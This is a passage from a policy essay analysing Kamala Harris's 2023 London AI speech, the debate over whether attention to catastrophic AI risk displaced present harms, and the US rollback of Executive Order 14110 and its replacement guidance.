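Most of what followed was about the administration's record and plans. From Biden's order, Harris highlighted a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals, the duty on developers to submit test results, and tools to help consumers recognise AI-generated content. She said technology companies would create these tools, but the order did not require them to. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step. She argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. She wanted Congress to legislate quickly, whereas Sunak had declined less than a week earlier to rush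 to regulate. She also pointed out that existing laws on privacy and consumer protection already applied to AI companies.

### Where "existential to whom" comes from

The question "existential to whom?" appears in an anonymous White House official's background notes, not in Harris's speech. The notes reached the press about half an hour before she began. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, circulated them as that day's pool reporter, the journalist who accompanies a politician and shares notes with other press. The official wrote that Harris had "often asked" the question to make the point that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while present harms can feel existential to the individuals who suffer them. According to the official, many people in the debate wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophe, but Harris believed governments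 could and must address both.

If Harris had often asked the question before, she seems to have done so mostly in private. In May, *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) listed threats to security, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy without ranking them. On 12 July she met civil rights, labour and consumer leaders at the White House. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) noted her concern about racial bias and misinformation but did not record her using the word "existential".

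The idea behind the question had already come up at that meeting. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, published what its head, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told Harris there (CDT 2023). Givens warned that attention to generative AI, or to the long-term risks of highly capable models, might distract from what AI was already doing to Americans. She urged the administration to keep its momentum on consumer harms while also addressing other AI issues, which is roughly the position Harris took in London.

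Harris used the idea more freely after the speech. At Bletchley on 2 November, she said that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved" (White House, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023). She finally asked "Existential to whom?" in public at a New York Times conference on 29 November (White House, *Remarks by the Vice President in a Moderated Conversation*, 2023). She accepted that existential risks were real, but described a *Terminator*-style war between people and machines as "not a current threat". Her examples this time were an old person who gives away her savings because a cloned voice sounds like her grandson's, and a father jailed after flawed facial recognition picks him out while he is driving.

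### Real cases resembling her examples

Harris did not name anyone in London. The following cases illustrate her first three examples, and nothing shows that she had them in mind.

Two weeks after the speech, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short nursing care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made decisions about coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The patients had lost payment for particular care but not their membership of a plan. In Tennessee, however, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that the state had unlawfully ended people's Medicaid coverage, partly through errors in an automated eligibility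 system. That system applied fixed rules, so many people would not call it AI.

In April 2023 a court in Nassau County, New York, sentenced a 22-year-old man to six months in jail who had fabricated sexual images of women he knew from school and posted them on a pornography site. He was not an abusive partner, but the case shows how little skill or money the abuse required. New York had no adequate law against such deepfakes at the time, so prosecutors had to rely on other offences, including stalking.

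Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter on video. They held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on a face match alone. Randal Reid's case is closer to the version Harris told in New York. Police in Georgia stopped his car in November 2022 because of a faulty face match in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent six days in jail. No court convicted either man, so "wrongfully imprisoned" was a little stronger than these facts support.

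### Three ways to read the argument

Harris may have been making a claim about what the word "safety" covers. On this reading, safety means protection from serious harm, and AI already causes some serious harm, so AI safety includes dealing with it. Her examples only have to show that the harm is serious, and they do. British officials had already accepted a scope this broad, since their own definition of AI safety covered harm to a single person. Harris disagreed with them about which part of the subject deserved an international summit.

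However, a broad definition of safety leaves open what a safety institute should work on. A government that uses "safety" for tests of both weapons risk and bias can keep a promise to improve safety by doing whichever tests are easier.

The speech can also be read as claiming that present harms deserve at least as much attention as catastrophe. Harris's wording gives this reading little support, because she spoke of "additional" threats that "also" demanded action. The balance of the speech supports it more, since she described the catastrophic threats in a few sentences and gave far more time to rights, consumers and democracy. But to rank present harms first, she would have needed other reasons, such as that they were certain or that officials already knew how to reduce many of them.

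Considering how a harm feels to its victim makes both AI's present harms and its potential catastrophes seem graver, so it cannot settle how to rank them. If losing your life or liberty is existential for you, then an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be existential for each of them, even before counting the survivors' losses or humanity's future.

On a third reading, Harris was redefining "existential". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term for outcomes that would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and also cites a broader one from Nick Bostrom that covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Both definitions specify whose existence is at stake. Harris left that open,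 so that a threat is existential only *for* someone or something. Ordinary English allows this, as when people call a lawsuit existential for a small company.

The objection is that "existential" then changes meaning partway through the argument. Suppose someone argues that existential threats demand global action, that losing a health plan is existential for the patient, and that losing a health plan therefore demands global action. The first premise is plausible if "existential" means threatening humanity's survival, and the second if it means ruinous for one person. No single meaning makes both plausible, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

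Harris can answer the objection by falling back on her claim about scope, that AI safety includes present harms. That conclusion still follows if "very serious" replaces "existential" in every example. She also hedged in London, saying that these threats "feel" existential to many people. Her remark to reporters the next day is harder to defend, because she said then that the definition itself could differ.

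Harris could have made her argument without the word "existential", but she probably used it because it carried prestige in the debate. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 CNN interview in which Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Harris's questions work well as a reply to that kind of comparison, whether or not she knew of the interview.

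Kasirzadeh notes that people usually separate existential from social risks by two tests, how widely the harm spreads and whether anyone can recover from it. Harris changed only the first test, and her examples differ on the second. An elderly man who loses treatment may die, while Williams, though badly wronged, went home the next day and eventually received compensation.

### Disinformation and the accumulative hypothesis

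The democracy example differs from the other three because it concerns an institution that millions of people depend on. Participants in the fourth Bletchley roundtable made a similar claim the same day. It might be possible to call such a threat existential without changing the word's meaning, and Kasirzadeh's paper, which appeared two months after the speech, offers a way to test this.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system that escapes control and destroys humanity. Ord explicitly accepts this view and rules out combinations of events that are bad only when added together. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and interact. They weaken economies, political institutions and people's trust in one another until a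 fairly modest shock sets off a chain of failures and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

Kasirzadeh's list of social risks includes disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Disinformation, for example, could lead voters to stop believing official results, and governments could lose the authority to impose unpopular measures. If a pandemic then arrived, people might ignore the health authorities because they had learned to distrust every recording and statistic. Although disinformation would not have caused the pandemic, it would have helped make it a crisis the country could not survive.

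Harris claimed much less than this when she asked whether disinformation was existential for democracy, because a country can lose its democracy without humanity losing its future. Spain and Chile became democracies again after long dictatorships. To meet Kasirzadeh's definition, the damage would have to spread across many countries, combine with other failures and become irreversible. Harris's example therefore describes a possible contributor to existential risk rather than an existential risk in itself.

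The other three examples could also weaken a society, but only in large numbers. Thousands of wrongful arrests, for instance, might persuade a whole community that the police and courts are not worth obeying.

One problem with the accumulative hypothesis is that nobody knows how much disruption would be too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves the question of critical thresholds for other work. Without an answer, it is easy to link almost any social problem to the end of the world through a long enough chain of steps, but hard to show that a particular chain is likely. Her argument shows that someone who worries about extinction can also have reasons to care about disinformation, but it doesn't establish how much of its budget a government should spend on either.

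### What Harris announced

The speech came with a package of initiatives, which the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes in detail.

| Initiative | What it involved | Which framing it served |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Tests and guidelines for dangerous capabilities; technical guidance on discrimination, privacy and labelling AI content | Both |
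| Draft rules for the government's use of AI | Impact assessments, monitoring, consultation and a way to appeal | Present harms |
| Declaration on military AI | 30 more countries endorsed norms on legal review, training and testing | Neither clearly |
| Philanthropic pledge | More than $200 million from ten foundations | Mainly present harms |
| Robocall hackathon | A contest to build tools that block calls using cloned voices | Present harms |
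| Call for standards on content authentication | Ways to trace official content and identify fabricated media | Mainly present harms |
| Planned pledge with the Freedom Online Coalition | Rights-respecting use of AI by a group of 38 governments | Present harms |

The institute's stated mandate came closest to covering the full spectrum of risks Harris had described, though its published tests later concentrated on catastrophic risk. The draft rules became OMB's memorandum M-24-10, which provided the programme's strongest protection against present harms.

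The military declaration is hard to classify as a response to either present harms or catastrophic risk. It commits countries to keep their use of AI within international humanitarian law, which protects people in wars already under way, but its norms on safeguards and testing might also prevent an accident that escalates a conflict. The United States had issued the legally non-binding text in February, and Harris was announcing new supporters, which included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, Russia or India.

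The philanthropic pledge was the clearest departure from the summit's agenda. The donors were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, the Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They promised to support work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. None of these subjects is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. Mozilla had also signed the open letter criticising the summit.

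Because the money was private, Harris did not need Congress to approve it, but she could not direct it either. The White House did not say how much of the $200 million was new or when the foundations would spend it. The funding gave groups working on present harms some counterweight to Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risk. Six of the ten foundations later joined four others in Humanity AI, a coalition that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years.

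### How people received the speech

When Harris visited Downing Street that evening, Sunak told her that her speech had been "incredibly significant" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). He was hosting her in front of reporters and could hardly have said anything else, so his praise is weak evidence of what he thought about her definition of safety.

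Others in Britain were less pleased, mainly because of the timing. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) reported that some executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow the summit. Harris had also invited several research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, who founded an AI company in London, complained that this undermined "the core focus" of the summit. A source in the British technology department said it was not necessarily bad for the Americans to announce so much that week, but admitted that officials would rather guests stayed until the end.

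Many journalists read the speech as disagreeing with Sunak. One article, which the American campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2024) later reprinted, called it "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit". The New York Times ran the headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". Her office was happy enough with that reading to include the headline in the White House's selection of the day's coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. But the headline drops the hedge about what "feels" existential and leaves only the redefinition of "existential", the weakest of the three readings.

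Civil society groups had good reason to welcome the speech, because Harris repeated much of their criticism of the summit. Michael Frank of CSIS thought she had arguably offered a "more diplomatic version" of it. Harris also promised the groups a larger part in making policy, and told reporters the next day that giving civil society an equal voice had been an American priority. Most of the groups in London that week, however, did not attend the summit at Bletchley.

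The harshest review of Harris's speech came from Angus Colwell in the British conservative magazine The Spectator. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, he called the speech "impressively rubbish" and complained that she had fallen back on the language of civil rights, which she was comfortable with, when the issue might be that a badly programmed technology "might kill all of us".

Colwell also made a more interesting objection, that people already throw patients off health plans by mistake, spread falsehoods and jail the innocent, and AI is supposed to make up for human error. He is partly right, because the harm attributable to a hiring or policing system is only what it adds to the harm people would have done without it, and some systems may reduce harm. Harris did not make this comparison. But Colwell overlooks that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it,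 while a prejudiced clerk can turn away only the people who come to one desk.

Some people who worried about extinction went further than Colwell and concluded that Harris had more or less rejected their cause. They argued that she had mentioned catastrophe out of politeness to her hosts and then dropped it, and that nobody who truly feared human extinction would compare it to a health insurance problem. This is unfair, because in the second half of the speech she cited the compulsory reporting of safety tests and announced the new institute. Others in the same camp thought her private beliefs mattered less than the administration's record, which they considered good. *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was similarly mild and presented her interest in present harms as an addition to her work on catastrophic risk.

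The speech probably didn't change anything at the summit. The participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration the same day, and diplomats normally agree the wording of such a text before the day it is issued. On 2 November a reporter asked Harris whether the other leaders had moved towards considering the full spectrum of risks. She answered that the American voice had been "significant" and that disinformation was among most leaders' biggest concerns, but she did not name a government that had changed its position.

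## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaced present harms

In London, Harris assumed that governments could deal with present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time. Many people who worked on present harms were less sure, and had argued since the spring of 2023 that the focus on catastrophe was drawing attention away from those harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the catastrophic risks are real.

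### How critics put the argument in 2023

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected as soon as the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, said in its *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She worried about Google's and Microsoft's hold on the market, creative workers' jobs and exaggerated claims about AI products. In May, Mittelstadt and his Oxford colleague Sandra Wachter wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" did a disservice to the people AI was already affecting.

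The best-known version of the displacement charge is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that talk of extinction suited technology companies and made it harder to regulate the harm AI was already doing. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants governments to drop the subject of extinction, but it does not answer the charge of displacement, because a risk can deserve attention and still draw it away from present harms.

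Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Myers West and Kak's *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon* contrasted the company heads' warning about extinction with the harm to people already kept in custody or denied health cover because of algorithms.

### Attention, staff time and company influence

These critics used "distraction" to describe at least three mechanisms, which need different kinds of evidence.

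One way catastrophic risk could displace present harms is by taking up public attention. People follow only a few issues at a time and take cues from each other about which ones matter, so a frightening story about extinction may push out a dull one about credit scores. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four researchers made the general point that attention is finite, but they mainly worried that AI would distract people from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

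Officials' time is also limited, and the competition for it is easier to see. A civil servant who spends October preparing a session on loss of control over AI cannot spend that month on welfare benefits software. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the American campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in autumn 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones would divert money and legislators' attention. This could happen even if the public never heard about the risk of extinction.

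The remaining mechanism is that companies steer governments towards regulating future models instead of current products. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, doubted the motives of the executives who signed the extinction statement, because they were among the few people able to stop the work they were warning about. In Fast Company Middle East, she compared them to an American president publicly asking somebody to issue an executive order. She thought such statements drew attention away from job losses, copyright infringement and violations of privacy.

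The harms Whittaker lists are ones that people attribute to the leading developers' own products. OpenAI had much less to gain from distracting officials from tenant screening, since other companies make most of that software. Under the theory about company influence, neglect of copyright and privacy is therefore more likely than neglect of housing discrimination or police face matching.

### The case that the two concerns help each other

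People who reject the displacement argument point out that the two causes need some of the same tools, especially testing and disclosure. Kak's own remarks at Bletchley support them. Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, welcomed the momentum towards independent testing before release, although she called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile and wanted enforceable consequences when testers found harm. Someone worried about biological weapons could have asked for the same things. But Kak also asked what would happen to AI systems already on the market, which a rule about future releases would not cover.

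Interest in one danger may increase interest in another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case about AI in general. A voter who starts reading about AI because of a story on extinction may go on to read about deepfakes, and a legislator who hires an adviser on AI can ask her about both. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

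*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the most careful analysis of the argument's logic, breaking it into causal steps and questioning each one. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT's success probably explains both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not mean it led anyone to neglect present harms, and companies have expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation, but this is a weaker claim than the critics', because executives can do that without mentioning extinction.

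People who give priority to catastrophic risk have the opposite worry, that once "AI safety" includes bias, jobs, copyright and misinformation, the few specialists who can test for dangerous capabilities will spend their time on subjects that many other people already cover. This is also a displacement argument, and its supporters need the same kind of proof.

American state politics is one place to look for that proof. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the percentage of state committee reports on AI that mention a given risk with the percentage of sources in the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of research on AI risks, that mention it. If committees rarely mentioned a danger that researchers often wrote about, people worried about catastrophe could point to the gap. But the gap might also reflect a sensible division of labour, because states run schools, police forces and benefit offices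 and have little experience of testing frontier models.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June, all through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys. Nobody could take part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

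Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, which covered only existential risks for one group, only immediate risks for another and only benefits for the third. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences between the groups would come from the content rather than the writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the "distraction hypothesis".

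The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
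| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. In the June experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

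The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. Critics had predicted such a fall, expecting present harms to seem smaller beside extinction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in June. Working back from June's uncorrected p-value of 0.45, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The article's title is firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

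The design has other limits. Five headlines are little exposure compared with the months of coverage in 2023, and by 2024 many people in the control group had presumably heard the warnings already. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space on the front page. In a summary published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, and the experiments support that wording well.

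### What public opinion can show about officials

The experiments show that reading about extinction did not make voters stop caring about bias or job losses, so politicians who neglected those subjects could not easily blame the public. The experiments do not show how ministers chose what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence that individuals were not distracted, but leaves open what happened to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

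If the British public in 2023 resembled the 2024 participants, it was more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones when Sunak's officials chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's main topics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages with 1,063 people and also found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for a campaign group, so they had a practical interest in the answer. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe probably reached the summit's agenda more through scientists and company heads than through voters.

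### Measurements of attention in the press and in politics

The widest count of news coverage spans 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise and classify the negative effects described in them. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks, which included job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0 per cent, while existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent.

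The existential category does not cover all catastrophic risk. The researchers put help with biological and chemical weapons under content safety, along with child abuse material and toxic speech. That category came to 8.29 per cent. Even if all of those articles were about weapons, the two categories together would total at most 15.5 per cent, less than half the share for legal and rights-related risks.

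The figures are rough because paywalls and dead links excluded nearly three-quarters of the articles selected for collection, and GPT-4o put 14.6 per cent of the summaries into plainly wrong categories in a check against 1,060 human classifications. The published totals cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether coverage of discrimination fell in May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, and then recovered.

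The same three researchers looked more closely at coverage in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Overall, the coverage again gave the most attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Among American outlets, those on the right gave the most space to malicious use and those on the left to socioeconomic and environmental risks, so an outlet's politics seems to influence which risks its readers hear about.

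Even if discrimination's share of AI coverage fell, the number of articles about it could have risen. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that coverage grew so much after November 2022 that almost any topic connected with AI took up more space than before. The tone of coverage also became more cautious, and at times alarmist.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) is a Swedish study of opinion pages from 2000 to 25 October 2023, a week before Bletchley. The search found 74 articles that were really about AI. Unusually, the study relied on human readers, three academics who judged whether risk was central to each article's argument. Thirty-one articles were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones, and 32 about neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased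 more.

No politician or computer scientist in the sample of Swedish opinion articles wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. Opinion pages in one small country are weak evidence about London or Washington, but they show that existential warnings in that country's debate coexisted with a larger increase in warnings about ordinary risks.

Parliamentary records are harder to use. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what members said about threats, and control of workers by AI another 19.5 per cent, but a study of debates about work was unlikely to find much about bioweapons. In the US Congress, members of both parties introduced bills in 2023 on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, so the extinction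 warnings did not stop them from drafting laws on more immediate problems.

In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about catastrophic risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on present harms, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. Grants take months to arrange, so this rules out only a rapid collapse in funding.

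### How the mechanisms fit the order and the summit

Executive Order 14110 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the displacement argument. Biden signed it after six months of public talk about extinction, and it still had long passages on housing, health, work and justice. Buolamwini, who had warned about diverted attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Most of the officials who had to carry it out worked in separate departments, so the housing officials who wrote about tenant screening, for example, would not otherwise have been surveying AI developers.

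Competition for staff was more likely inside NIST and the White House, where the same small teams handled both present harms and catastrophic risk. The safety provisions also had more deadlines than the civil rights provisions. But this does not prove that safety work took deadlines away from civil rights, since many of the civil rights provisions depended on regulators whom Biden chose not to direct.

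The theory about company influence only partly fits the order. As Whittaker's account would predict, the compute threshold exempted every model the public was using, and the order called only for recommendations on copyright. However, the companies remained subject to existing consumer and civil rights law, which the order did not weaken.

At Bletchley, by contrast, present harms did have to compete with catastrophic risk for attention, because the organisers chose to give societal harms only one of the eight roundtables. CSIS reported that many in civil society thought powerful companies had co-opted the idea of AI safety. The summit's results did suit the companies in some respects, because the promises about testing concerned their next models and the Declaration does not mention copyright.

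Whether the summit displaced work on present harms depends on what Sunak would have done otherwise. Without the extinction statement, he probably would not have held a summit on discrimination. He might have held one about attracting investment, or none at all. Similarly, when the government announced the £100 million taskforce in April 2023, the taskforce's main purpose was to help Britain build and adopt AI, including in public services. The turn to frontier safety may therefore have displaced the promotion of AI more than any work to help people harmed by AI.

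The critics have a stronger case about who attended the summit. Kak complained at Bletchley that she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices. Company heads got two days with ministers, an opportunity most people who wanted rules for existing products did not have.

### Telling displacement from a division of labour

The British government defended its agenda by saying that other forums were handling present harms. A critic could call the same programme displacement, while a defender could call it a division of labour. Deciding between them would require looking outside the summit.

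If the work were divided, somebody else would be responsible for present harms, with staff, money and a deadline. Signs of displacement would include officials transferred from present harms to catastrophic risk, a bill on automated decisions dropped to make time for frontier safety, or a regulator whose budget fell as the new institute's grew. The best evidence would be internal papers showing that ministers gave up a measure on present harms to focus on catastrophic risk. Without such papers, researchers could compare departments or countries that took up catastrophic risk at different times, and check whether enforcement against discrimination slowed afterwards.

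In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help existing regulators develop their skills in AI, a tenth of the taskforce's initial budget. This was little for the bodies it expected to deal with most present harms, so even if the government meant to divide the work between them and the taskforce, it funded their part poorly. But the small sum does not show that the regulators would have received more if Sunak had not worried about losing control of AI.

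Claims about company influence need evidence about lobbying. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. It was trying to limit rules on its current products, but it did so with an ordinary legal argument, not by frightening officials about the future. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) classifies the 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings and the themes of their testimony. Researchers could extend this method by tracing which witnesses' proposals reached a draft law.

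### Proposals to reconcile the two

Several writers tried to settle this dispute. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who both study the ethics of technology, argued that people can take both kinds of risk seriously. They wanted people to judge how serious a risk is separately from the politics surrounding it, such as whom a warning benefits. This is good advice, since a warning can be true even if a company issues it for selfish reasons. But Sætra and Danaher accepted that people would continue to disagree about probabilities, and a minister choosing between two projects needs some view of them.

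The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House office that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, proposed a "sociotechnical" approach in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that technical means alone cannot make an AI system safe, because its effects depend on the institutions and people around it, and that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms count. Adopting their approach would have changed Bletchley's guest list and probably its agenda. But they focused more on who should set priorities than on what the priorities should be, and a more representative group might still disagree on that.

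Another approach links the two kinds of harm causally. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, for example by damaging the political systems that have to respond to those risks. Kasirzadeh later developed a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis. The drawback for people campaigning against present harms is that this approach ranks those harms by how much they contribute to existential risk. Disinformation ranks high by that standard, but wrongly refusing a family a flat hardly counts, even though the refusal may be illegal and cheap to prevent.

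Asking experts to rank the risks has not settled the matter either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who each chose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5 per cent chose the centralisation of power and 22.1 per cent chose disinformation. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each area.

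## How the United States reversed the order, and what survived

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was item (ggg) in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14148 opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy, and its statement of purpose does not mention AI. Its single line on Executive Order 14110 removed the provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Officials later decided, agency by agency, what would happen to most of the work done under those provisions.

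### What ended at once and what did not

The duty to report on the most powerful models ended immediately. The Commerce Department had collected the information on Biden's instructions, and its permanent rule was still a proposal, so there was no regulation to repeal. Companies could then train a model using more than 10^26 operations without telling the government. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it the same way.

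Much else remained in force after the revocation, because guidance lasts until the agency that issued it withdraws it, a contract runs for its agreed term, and only Congress can repeal a statute. On 21 January the Fair Housing Act, the budget office's memorandum M-24-10 and the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic still applied. Regulations are especially slow to undo, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Hospitals and insurers still had to start complying with the health department's rule on discriminatory software on 1 May 2025, more than three months after the revocation.

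Trump dealt with this remainder on 23 January in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that were or might be inconsistent with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The order also gave the budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18.

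### What M-25-21 kept

On 3 April, ten days after the deadline, the new budget director, Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept more of Biden's rules than its title suggests. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that it merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI. The new definition closely follows the two it replaced.

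Most of the practices that M-24-10 required for both categories remain, including testing, an independently reviewed impact assessment, monitoring and the duty to stop using a system that does not comply. The grounds for a waiver are nearly unchanged.

Vought's largest cut was M-24-10's check for differences in a model's accuracy between demographic groups. He requires agencies to describe in their impact assessments any data about legally protected groups and any planned steps against harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and to watch for violations of civil rights law. An agency could do all this without comparing a model's error rates for Black and white applicants.

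Vought also dropped the opt-out and the duty to notify people whom a model had harmed. Agencies now have to offer the public a way to submit feedback, "where appropriate", instead of consulting affected communities. Fraud detection is still on the list of presumed high-impact uses, so an agency that uses a model to flag disability claims as possible fraud must assess and test it. A claimant whose claim is flagged should have a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But the memorandum no longer requires the agency to tell her that the model counted against her, so she may not know there is anything to appeal.

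The list of presumed uses shrank from 28 groups to 15. It still includes face matching, crime forecasting, and decisions on benefits and federal hiring, but no longer covers child protection or the screening of private tenants. An agency could still conclude that a system used for either purpose meets the general definition.

The new deadline for agencies is 3 April 2026, sixteen months after Biden's, and limited pilot projects are exempt. The tone also changed. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Chief AI Officers were to be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy. MeriTalk also reported that a second memorandum, M-25-22, had replaced M-24-18.

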